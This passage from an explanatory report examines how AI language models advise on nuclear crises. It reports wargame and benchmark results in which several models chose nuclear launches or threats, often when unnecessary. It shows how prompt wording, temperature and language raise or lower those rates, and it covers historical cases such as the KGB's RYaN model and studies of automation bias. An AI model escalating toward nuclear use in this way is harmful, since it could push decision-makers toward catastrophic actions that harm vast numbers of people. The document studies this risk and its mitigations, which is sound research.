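Touchent's experiment also included some models released after those Payne tested. With English prompts, when the country was already winning and a launch was unnecessary, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 percent. When the country was about to lose, the rates rose to 90, 97 and 100 percent, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, launched in only 10 percent of runs even then. The language of the prompt also changed some of these rates considerably.

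In English, Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead but nearly always launched when its side was losing, so a single average of its behaviour can mislead. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly under a deadline. A leader who is losing a war is also the most likely to consider nuclear weapons, so a model that shows restraint only when its side is not losing offers little protection.

Leading AI companies have since released newer models than any in these experiments. More capable models may reason better about the consequences of a nuclear strike, but the results so far don't show a steady trend toward restraint. Xu and colleagues found escalation in models newer than those Rivera tested, and results differ widely between models of the same generation.

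### Whether better prompts and settings reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter argue that simple changes can solve much of the problem. They ran the quiet opening of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model without much safety training, which they expected to be hard to control. They first lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Then they restored the original setting and tried three additions to the prompt, each under about 50 words. They ran each version ten times.

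| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | Less than 1 point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

With the last instruction, the model took no nuclear actions. Without it, the model averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country in each simulation, or about six across all ten runs. Giving the model expert knowledge about escalation helped much less than telling it to think about avoiding escalation.

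Elbaum and Panter conclude from this that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature. One small model and one scenario are weak support for that conclusion, as they partly admit. They also measured restraint without considering whether it was wise or whether the countries achieved their other goals, so a model that gave in to every threat could have scored very well. Some escalation remained even with the de-escalation instruction. By the last day, the average score was 6.5 with the instruction and 11.1 without it.

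Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to give its most probable answer, which helps if dangerous answers are rare. But if a nuclear threat is the most probable answer to a question, lowering the temperature makes the model recommend it even more often. A lower temperature also doesn't remove the differences between models. Elbaum and Panter mention an earlier study by Jensen and colleagues in which one model escalated far more than another, although both had a temperature of zero.

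Asking a model to think harder does not necessarily make it more cautious. Payne's models had to reflect every turn on the risk of miscalculation but still escalated. In Touchent's experiment, an instruction to write out all internal analysis in English raised Claude Sonnet's rate of unnecessary launches from 40 to 93 percent. The instruction that worked for Elbaum and Panter seems to have done so because it told the model what to think about.

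Prompts can also increase escalation. In the benchmark, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the situation threatened the country's survival and that some officials wanted a strategic nuclear strike. DeepSeek then chose nuclear options 8 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 and GLM about 4 points more often. The other five models showed no significant change. In a real crisis, officials might well type such sentences because they were true. A government could build an instruction to be cautious into its software, but it would have to test whether the instruction still worked after a user added several paragraphs about an existential threat.

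### From a model's choice to a human decision

None of these experiments shows how often a person with launch authority would follow a model's advice. In Rivera's and Payne's games the models made the decisions themselves, and in Jensen's and Touchent's experiments no leader read the models' recommendations. Computer Weekly points out that Payne's study did not test automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Jensen and colleagues want future studies to include people and test whether the models' tendencies change people's decisions. A model that rarely suggests nuclear threats could do more harm than one that often does, if officials are less likely to recognise its bad suggestions.

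## How gaps in the historical record and Cold War assumptions shape the advice

Every assessment starts from assumptions about adversaries, forces and likely events. Human analysts get these from training and experience, while an AI system gets them from the text it learned from, the documents and rules its operators give it, and the wording of the question. Most of this material derives from the history of nuclear weapons, which is short, partly secret and dominated by two countries.

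### What the record lacks

No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, when no other country had any. All writing since then about how a nuclear exchange would start, spread or end is theory, planning, gaming or fiction, and no real exchange has shown which of it is right. Elbaum and Panter point out that LLMs cannot determine on their own what is true or detect when relevant context is missing.

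The absence of nuclear war sets only a loose limit on the risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 3.8 percent a year for the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of avoiding it. The record is therefore consistent with an annual risk anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 4 percent.

Payne raises the possibility of survivorship bias, since the only crises available to study ended without nuclear use. A model trained on them might rate nuclear threats as fairly safe, because no threat in its data led to nuclear war. It might also assign no probability to an attack and so fail to identify a real one.

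Many near misses stayed secret for decades. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Histories written before the torpedo became public knowledge leave this out, and some of them are probably still in the training data of today's models. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 became public only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Governments may be hiding other cases. A model trained on too few examples of accidents and false alarms will underestimate the chance that the next alarming event is one of them.

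Archives have also opened unevenly. According to Payne, the recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers in 1962 run to 43 hours and about 260,000 words. The surviving notes of the Soviet leadership's meetings are far shorter, and North Korea has released nothing comparable about its own nuclear decisions. A model's training data can therefore include records of American leaders doubting themselves in private, but it covers North Korea's leaders mainly through their public threats and what foreigners write about them. This could make some governments look more reckless than they are.

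Restraint leaves less text than confrontation. A leader who decides not to raise an alert level may leave no document, and some leaders have deliberately hidden their concessions. Kennedy helped end the 1962 Cuban missile crisis by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, admitted in 1989 that he had cut an explicit account of the deal. For decades, the most familiar version of the story suggested that the Soviet Union had given way to American firmness. A model that learned from that version could overestimate how well threats work compared with bargaining.

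### The same warning with two baselines

Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of cases without an attack. The probability that a warning is right also depends on the base rate, meaning how often attacks happen, so it is not necessarily 99 percent. The table shows what would happen in a million cases at two different base rates.

| | Base rate of 1 in 10,000 | Base rate of 1 in 100 |
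|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Attacks that set off a warning | 99 | 9,900 |
| Cases without an attack | 999,900 | 990,000 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,900 |
| Chance that a warning means an attack | about 1% | 50% |

The sensor is the same in both columns, so a warning multiplies the odds of an attack by 99 (0.99 divided by 0.01) in each, and the result depends on the starting odds. Raising the base rate a hundredfold has almost the same effect as a confirming report from a second, independent sensor. With the lower base rate, it would take two independent warnings to reach about 50 percent.

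History is little help in choosing between the columns. If each day counts as one case, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 means a 3.6 percent chance of an attack per year, which is close to the highest rate consistent with the record. A rate of 1 in 100 on ordinary days can be ruled out, because an attack would have come within months. It makes sense to assume a higher rate in a severe crisis, but nobody knows how much higher. If there have been 30 days as dangerous as the worst of October 1962, and each carried a 1 in 100 chance of attack, there would still have been a 74 percent chance that all 30 passed without one.

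The base rate in a crisis is therefore mostly a judgement about the adversary. A program that calculates probabilities explicitly can display the number it starts from so that an officer can dispute it, but an LLM may have no such number. Its starting estimate comes from its training and the prompt, and a user who writes that relations are the worst since 1962 may raise that estimate without noticing.

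### How Cold War assumptions get in

The most obvious way Cold War assumptions reach the advice is through training text. Payne notes that models learn from a large Cold War literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and suggests this as one reason his models used them so readily. Another reason he suggests is that models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev.

A military AI system may also draw on doctrine by searching a library of official documents and adding relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. But governments publish doctrine partly to deter their rivals, so it may not describe what they would do. Models also bring up doctrine without being given documents. When Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of answers from their benchmark, 25 percent of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An American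 planner could not tell from the policy itself whether China would keep to it in a losing war.

Cold War assumptions can also enter through scenario templates. Payne's two fictional leaders closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. One is a young, Harvard-educated president with early setbacks in foreign policy, and the other is an unpredictable party leader of humble origins. The president's intelligence assessment describes the rival's tolerance for risk as "dangerously high". The list of possible actions is adapted from the 44-step escalation ladder that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965.

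Payne anticipates the objection that this setting primed the models to re-enact the Cold War. He replies that some historical grounding is useful, that every model played both sides, and that the models behaved very differently from one another in the same setting. Those differences show that the setting did not determine everything, but it could still have made all of the models more likely to use force. Swapping sides would not reveal that effect, because both sides came from the same period. In one game, Claude justified a threat to destroy cities partly by citing "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'", so at least some of the scenario's wording entered its reasoning. A better test would run the same game with countries and leaders that don't resemble the Cold War rivals.

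Jensen and colleagues based their scenarios partly on academic work on nuclear crises and databases of past disputes, then removed details that identified particular cases. This hides the countries involved but may keep the structure of the original crisis. The standard colours of wargaming, blue for friends and red for enemies, also fit a contest between two camps. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a laboratory that works for the US military, still used them when it tested whether an LLM could replace a human player. The Department of the Air Force has scheduled a winter 2026 first release for WarMatrix, wargaming software that teams people with machines. Such software makes it easier to run a scenario many times, but repeated runs of the same template share its assumptions.

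Finally, the user's question can bring assumptions into the advice. Someone who asks "How do we restore deterrence?" assumes that deterrence has failed, and someone who asks "What will they do if we show weakness?" assumes that restraint is weakness. A model that doesn't challenge the assumption may repeat it in its answer, where it looks like a finding.

### Assumptions written by hand at RAND

In the 1980s, researchers at the RAND Strategy Assessment Center had to write their assumptions into a computer program one rule at a time. The Pentagon had asked for better ways to study how a war with the Soviet Union might develop. *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) describes automated wargames in which decision models replaced the human teams. A Red Agent represented the Soviet Union, a Blue Agent the United States, and a Green Agent other countries. A fourth program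 calculated the results of battles.

*A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes how the team built simulated Soviet leaders, called "Ivans", and American ones, called "Sams". The team made several of each because nobody knew how real leaders would behave. For each one, an analyst first wrote a short essay about the leader's view of the world, then filled in a checklist of traits, such as willingness to take risks, and sketched how the leader might escalate or end a war. Finally, the analyst turned all this into "if-then" rules. One example rule made an Ivan treat NATO mobilisation as strategic warning of a conventional war in Europe. Taken alone, that rule does not allow for the possibility that NATO is mobilising out of fear.

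In a game, each model assessed the situation, updated its view of its opponent and chose a war plan. It could then test the plan in its own simulation and pick another if the first failed.

The prototypes mostly dealt with wars that began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, though the team noted that Soviet writers began similar scenarios with American aggression. The team assumed that every Sam was a "status-quo power" with no wish to expand, while an Ivan could be anything from content to "adventurous". Davis and colleagues acknowledged that their framework did not deal well with a war in which both superpowers sent forces to a regional conflict, each believing that it was reacting to the other. This made the framework poorly suited to studying some of the most plausible forms of inadvertent escalation.

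The team could not check the rules against experience. Other "expert systems" of the time copied the methods of people who had proved their skill, but Davis and colleagues admitted that their field had no real experts, because there had been few superpower crises and no superpower wars. One reviewer complained that a version called Ivan K was unlike any Soviet leader the United States would face in a crisis, while others found it very realistic. One of the team's tests of success was whether the models considered the factors that people with high-level experience thought important, but this test could not reveal a mistake that all of those people shared.

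Davis later wrote that models of this kind "cannot be empirically validated" and that their main value is to make reasoning explicit. Even so, Davis (1989) hoped in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* that they could improve the information leaders receive in wargames and "quite possibly in real-world nuclear crises". Other models also lacked validation. According to The Dupuy Institute, which studies combat modelling, Davis and his RAND colleague Donald Blumenthal called the weak foundations of the Pentagon's combat models "the base of sand problem".

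The RAND program's assumptions were much easier to correct than an LLM's. Its rules were written in a language close to English, so an analyst with modest programming skills could find the rule about NATO mobilisation and change it. An LLM may have absorbed the same assumption from thousands of books and articles, so there is no single line to correct.

### Where the old assumptions may fail

During the Cold War, it was often reasonable to think of nuclear strategy as a contest between two rivals. Today's nine nuclear-armed states form 36 possible pairs. If the United States moves forces to deter China, Russia may see a threat to itself, and its response may alarm other countries. Identifying an attacker could also be harder. An AI system built around one main enemy might wrongly attribute to that enemy a missile launched from another country's submarine.

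Another common assumption, similar to the warnings in some of Payne's scenarios, is that backing down invites attack. It can, since a government that gives in to one nuclear threat may face another. But both sides made concessions in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and neither was attacked as a result. In Payne's games, conflicts sometimes escalated faster when each side found the other's threats credible. The assumption is most dangerous when a crisis starts with a false alarm. Lowering the alert level then corrects a mistake, and an adviser who calls it weakness makes that correction harder.

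Cold War analysts also worried that nuclear superiority would tempt a state to strike first. Davis thought people gave too much weight to such comparisons of forces. Most of the paths he worked out by which a leader might order a first strike involved desperation and fatalism rather than calculation. One of the ideas he considered most dangerous was that the enemy is almost certain to strike first. Davis answered that neither superpower could save itself by striking first, because the other would still have enough weapons to destroy it.

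That answer is less reassuring for a country with a small arsenal, which may fear losing all of its weapons in a surprise attack. Its weakness could then tempt it to strike early. Jensen and colleagues cite Pakistan, which threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. An AI system that looked for danger mainly on the stronger side could miss this risk.

### Whether the training text causes the escalation

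It seems plausible that models escalate because of the texts they were trained on, but this is hard to prove. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who worked on the 2024 wargame experiment led by Juan-Pablo Rivera, said it was "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation". According to The Decoder, an AI news site, her team suspects the cause is the literature in the training data, which usually highlights conflict, though Schneider also said, "We don't really know why that is."

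One result from that experiment fits the suspicion. GPT-4-Base, the only model without training on human ratings, escalated the most, as it might if it had learned to escalate from the text and the other models had learned restraint in later training. But such a model is also worse at following instructions, which might explain its behaviour. The test could also have contributed, because Rivera and colleagues drew on research about escalation to design both the game and its scoring (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024).

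Touchent also asked the nine models the board-game question in Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table shows how often some of them launched, with 30 runs for each combination.

| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, already winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
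| Gemini 3.1 Pro, already winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, already winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Using Japanese made the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro more restrained in some situations. It had little effect on the other five models, which launched in most runs in every language.

Touchent also varied the language of the prompt given to Claude Sonnet and told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, switching the reasoning from English to Japanese cut the launch rate from 93 to 37 percent. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, the rate was 80 percent, and that smaller drop from 93 could be due to chance. The language of the reasoning therefore seems to matter more than the language of the prompt.

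When Sonnet was already winning, it also used moral language more often in Japanese (80 percent of answers) than in English (43 percent), although nothing in the prompt called for it. Touchent attributes this to a focus on victims in Japanese writing about nuclear weapons. Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, for people and things exposed to the atomic bombs, including pianos and streetcars that survived. However, the models were not simply recalling 1945, since the Japanese name for Hiroshima appears only once in 8,646 records of their reasoning.

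This is the best evidence that language and culture affect the advice, because the model and the situation stay the same while the language changes. It doesn't isolate the effect of the training text, since companies may also do more safety training in some languages than in others. Claude Opus produced the translations, so small differences in wording could have affected the results, but Gemini's restraint in Japanese is unlikely to be explained by wording alone. English is not always the most dangerous language, since French and Portuguese raised Gemini's launch rate from 53 to 100 percent.

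Jensen and colleagues put nine nuclear-armed states into otherwise identical scenarios. On average, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 percent when advising Pakistan, and about 10 percent when advising the United States, the lowest rate of the nine. Claude, however, chose nuclear options most often for France and Pakistan.

An American analyst who asked a typical model to play North Korea in a wargame might therefore face an opponent about three times as likely to use or threaten nuclear weapons as the same model playing the United States. This could be a caricature drawn from hostile coverage. It could also be realistic, because North Korea has weaker conventional forces than its main enemies and so has fewer other ways to respond.

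Published doctrine explains some of the differences, but probably not all. Pakistan's high rate fits its threat of early use. But the United States had the lowest rate even though it has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. China has made that promise, yet its rate was close to that of Britain, which has not. Jensen and colleagues say that some differences may be strategically appropriate, and that nobody can call them bias without a neutral standard for comparison.

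Earlier work by the same think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found a different pattern. In *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. Its benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), covered foreign policy in general and tested older models such as GPT-4o. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because a model could recommend more conventional force for the United States and still avoid nuclear threats. But the models and questions changed between the two studies, while the historical record barely did. If the record alone determined how models treat each country, the pattern should have been more stable.

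Later training, such as training on human ratings, could also explain much of the variation between models, since the leading models probably learn from much of the same public text yet behave very differently. The models with the highest and lowest rates of nuclear answers in the 2026 benchmark were both Chinese, so the country where a model was developed doesn't explain the differences. Scenario design matters too, since goals and deadlines had large effects on GPT-5.2.

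Outsiders cannot separate these causes because the companies do not disclose their training data or exactly how they train their models. Jensen and colleagues say this is why they cannot explain the differences between models. Researchers could learn more by training two small models that are identical except for the nuclear history in their data, but the result might not hold for much larger ones. A government can test for the effects without knowing the cause. Before relying on an assessment, its analysts could change the country's name, translate the prompt or state a different base rate, and see whether the conclusion changes.

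## A precedent: the Soviet computer model that warned of an American attack

While RAND's researchers were writing rules for simulated Soviet leaders, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was using a computer model to warn actual Soviet leaders when their country was in danger. The model could not launch anything, but some commentators think it helped bring the world close to disaster. War on the Rocks quotes one who wrote that the superpowers "drew near to accidental nuclear war" because of computer models.

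The name RYaN comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Some documents use VRYAN, which adds the word "surprise". The main source on the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advised the White House on intelligence. The report stayed secret until the National Security Archive (2015), a private research institute in Washington, published it after trying for 12 years to obtain it. The Board reviewed hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, but it never saw the model itself.

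### A score for Soviet power

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and had it running before 1980. According to the Board, the KGB told the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without a computer model. Military and economic specialists built a database of about 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

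The program reduced all this to one number, Soviet power as a share of the combined power of the United States, which it fixed at 100.

| Score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The reading by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical level; below it, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

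Some KGB officers had expected technological progress to raise the score, but it fell.

Because the score is a ratio, different events can move it in the same way. A score of 60 falls to 45 if American power grows by a third or if Soviet power shrinks by a quarter, with the other side's power unchanged. A leader who saw only the number could not tell an American arms build-up from a Soviet economic decline.

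### Why a falling score meant danger

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. The program measured only relative strength, so a reading of 45 by itself meant only that the Soviet Union was losing a long competition. The analysts' assumption made the same reading a warning that a nuclear attack was becoming more likely, even if American intentions had not changed.

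Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB until 1982 and then led the country, does not seem to have held this premise consistently. In May 1981 he told KGB officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. Two months later he told East Germany's security minister that the Americans wanted superiority so that they could declare checkmate "without starting a war", and added, "Maybe I am wrong." *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a study of East German files on RYaN by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, quotes the remark. If the second view was right, a low score would have warned of political defeat rather than attack.

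The weights were also questionable. Factories, oil and manpower can decide a long conventional war, but a much weaker country can destroy a stronger one with nuclear weapons if enough of them survive the first strike. The Board thought an accurate model would have alarmed Soviet leaders anyway. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their military objectives. But that is still about 1,500 warheads, which would have given any American president a strong reason not to attack.

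### What the Board did not know

The Board had no list of the model's individual elements and admitted that it was unclear how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking. It suspected that a scientific-looking number appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, which is plausible but speculative.

The model apparently had no link to military operational plans, and the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its scores. But the report also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. Censors removed the words before this claim, so readers cannot tell who made it or whether the Board believed it.

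Even without a formal link, the score could have mattered by shaping what leaders believed. Soviet military doctrine favoured striking first if a NATO nuclear attack was imminent. A leader who already feared such an attack might have needed less evidence to conclude that one was coming.

### How demand for warnings produced them

In 1981 Andropov made signs of an American attack the KGB's top collection priority. Moscow told its stations abroad to watch for war plans and missile preparations, but also for movements of gold, high-grade jewellery and rare paintings. Some officers thought the short deadlines led to poorly conceived instructions. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had learned nothing new.

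According to the Board, none of the London officers who worked on these reports believed a surprise attack was imminent, but they sent alarming material because Moscow wanted it. Headquarters gave special praise to a report on a local campaign for blood donors. A junior officer heard a BBC item about cruise missiles and sent it as an urgent message. The reports usually left out their sources and context, so an ordinary news story could look like confirmation from a secret source.

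The Board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which anxious Soviet leaders demanded more reports, which made them more anxious. Chaudhry and Klein fear a similar loop between two rivals' AI systems, but the Soviet cycle ran inside a single government, and people wrote every report.

A long list of warning signs makes the problem worse. By 1986 the KGB and its East German partners had settled on 292 indicators. If each had, say, a 2 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight, independently of the others, then on average about six would appear with no attack planned, and the chance that none would appear is about 0.3 percent. Schaefer and colleagues found no sign that the two services had ranked the indicators or decided how many would amount to a warning.

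### Able Archer 83 and the cost of rejecting an explanation

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The Board also reported that helicopters had carried nuclear weapons to the units that would use them, and that Soviet commanders had suspended all flights except intelligence missions for about a week.

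The Board had little doubt that the Soviets were worried, but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge". American intelligence had detected no large-scale mobilisation. The Board's explanations included terrible relations with Washington, Andropov's serious illness and a Soviet belief that NATO would use an exercise to hide a real attack, but it did not cite any reading from the model.

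Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, saw the alert and chose not to escalate. The Board thought the American officers had done the right thing by instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet moves might mean.

In 1984 American intelligence agencies twice concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board criticised them for giving the president one confident answer. It wanted analysts to set out every major explanation and judge both how likely it was and how dangerous it would be to reject it if it were true. The table applies this method to the Board's three explanations of Soviet behaviour, using invented numbers.

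| Explanation | Probability | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda to slow the American military build-up | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| A Kremlin power struggle or an excuse for a poor economy | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Real fear of an American first strike | 15% | 100 | 15 |

Multiplying the two judgements, which the Board did not propose, shows why the least likely explanation may deserve the most attention. An AI system that gave a leader only the most probable explanation would leave out the least likely one.

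This method is incomplete, however, because Soviet leaders could have used the same reasoning to justify RYaN, since an American surprise attack was unlikely but would have been catastrophic to ignore. Analysts should therefore also estimate the harm that would follow from acting on an explanation that turns out to be false. An American commander who wrongly believed that the Soviets were frightened would have lost little by holding back, whereas a Soviet leader who wrongly believed that an attack was coming might have started a nuclear war.

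### The case that RYaN was not yet working

The historian Simon Miles uses Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak archives in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020) to argue that RYaN was only a "fledgling research and development project" in 1983. About a month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" on RYaN were still to come. Officials were still arguing about which indicators to include, and until early 1985 documents usually called RYaN a "problem" to solve rather than an operation.

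Many of those involved also distrusted the computers. A senior Communist Party official noted that American systems had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet attacks, and thought the Soviet government should be just as sceptical of its own scientists' systems. East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time".

Miles also finds no evidence that Soviet leaders considered a pre-emptive strike during Able Archer. The first two Politburo meetings after the exercise dealt mostly with domestic matters, and an East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. By Miles's account, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use, when frightened leaders would have been most likely to maintain the alert. Miles adds that the story that the exercise nearly led to war depends heavily on Oleg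 Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain.

This is strong evidence against the claim that RYaN nearly started a war. It is weaker evidence about the 100-point score, because Miles's documents mainly concern the search for warning signs. The score and the search may have been separate programs, or parts of one program at different stages. Gordievsky described a large model at the Soviet defence ministry that weighted military, economic and psychological factors. The system for tracking warning signs could have been unfinished in 1983 while an older model was already producing scores. But the Board's description of those scores rests on redacted sources, so historians cannot easily check it.

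### The National Security Archive's reply

Other scholars had made a similar case before Miles, and the National Security Archive (2018) had already answered them with Soviet documents. Eight days after Able Archer ended, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to tell apart from preparations for a real attack. A confidential military journal repeated the warning three months later, which suggests that it was not just propaganda. Ustinov was writing about Autumn Forge, the much larger series of manoeuvres that ended with Able Archer. Some Soviet officers knew the exercise only as Autumn Forge, which may help explain why their memoirs do not mention Able Archer.

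The Archive also doubts that Politburo minutes can settle the matter, because Andropov was governing from a hospital bed. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits, and that the Politburo did hold an emergency meeting in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

Both sides cite Viktor Yesin, a Soviet missile officer. Miles quotes him as saying that commanders knew NATO was conducting an exercise. The Archive's longer quotation includes his statement that they "couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a real strike. Yesin also recalled that missile forces were on heightened alert at the climax of the exercise, which is hard to reconcile with an alert that ended as the nuclear phase began.

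The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021) added a memorandum by Perroots, which describes intercepted signals showing that one Soviet air army's alert had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. These preparations do not establish that the Soviets had decided to use the weapons, and the Archive concedes there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch.

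Some of the missing evidence is still secret. Jones (2017), who worked at the Archive, noted that the most comprehensive British intelligence report remained classified and suggested that further releases might make the danger look even greater. But Miles cites a former member of the committee that produced the report, who said the report expressed even less alarm than the Board's. The State Department also quietly deleted records on the episode from its official history, and the National Security Archive (2025) republished them in November 2025.

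The Archive makes a good case that some senior Soviet officials were afraid, and Miles makes a good case that they did not think war was imminent. Both could be true, but neither side has shown that a computer's output caused the fear.

### What each account implies for AI advice

If the Board's account is right, a program with no launch authority regularly gave the Politburo a number that overstated the danger of an American attack. This fits the first two premises of the argument that advice alone can cause escalation, because the output reached decision-makers and erred in a dangerous direction. There is much less evidence for the third premise, that leaders adopted the error. In late 1984, with the score reportedly near its critical level, the Soviet Union agreed to resume arms talks with the United States. The Board thought one reason for the change of mood was that the expected attack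 had never come, which the program's measure of relative power could not take into account.

If Miles is right, distrust of unfinished software was an important safeguard. It may be a weaker one today, because officials have good reasons to trust AI systems that are useful for other work. Scepticism also did not stop the London officers from sending reports they did not believe. Miles's account also suggests that foreign governments can overestimate how much a rival relies on its warning system. An American analyst who learned that China had built such a system could not conclude from that alone that Chinese leaders relied on it.

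The score relied on a human assumption linking American superiority to a surprise attack, so a faster computer would not have solved the problem. Better data might even have made the warning more persuasive without making it more accurate.

The Board did not report that the score ever fell below 40, so we cannot tell from this case how Soviet leaders would have responded if it had. From 45, a 13 percent rise in American power would have pushed the score below 40.

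## Whether officials and leaders follow a machine's assessment

Historians cannot tell how much Soviet leaders believed RYaN's score, because nobody knows what they would have thought without it. Experiments avoid this problem by giving some people a machine's advice, withholding it from others and comparing their decisions. Most of these experiments have involved aircraft or ground targets rather than nuclear crises, and hardly any have tested people who might advise a president.

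### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, can lead someone to act on a wrong output, such as a false missile warning (an error of commission), or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine would do better.

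Algorithm aversion can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. In a nuclear crisis, the same mistake could lead officials to ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm.

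### Nine thousand people and an unidentified aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

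People who knew almost nothing about AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among those with some background in AI, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain the rise by arguing that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. Switching is only a mistake if the advice is wrong, so these rates measure how much people relied on AI, not how often it misled them.

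People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in harder rounds, and about 2 points more likely when the AI was described as extensively tested. They switched more often for a human than for the AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. The public may therefore trust an unproven machine more than an unproven person.

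Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft. The public is a much worse stand-in for a general or a head of state.

### Cadets and officers

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The analysis used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the survey respondents.

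This is encouraging, and the cadets' training may explain it. They also did better than the public in the practice rounds (77 percent correct, against 52 percent) and knew more about AI, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for both. However, the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and attitudes to AI may have changed in between.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure probably includes many rounds in which people had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so about 524 easy rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include the rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start.

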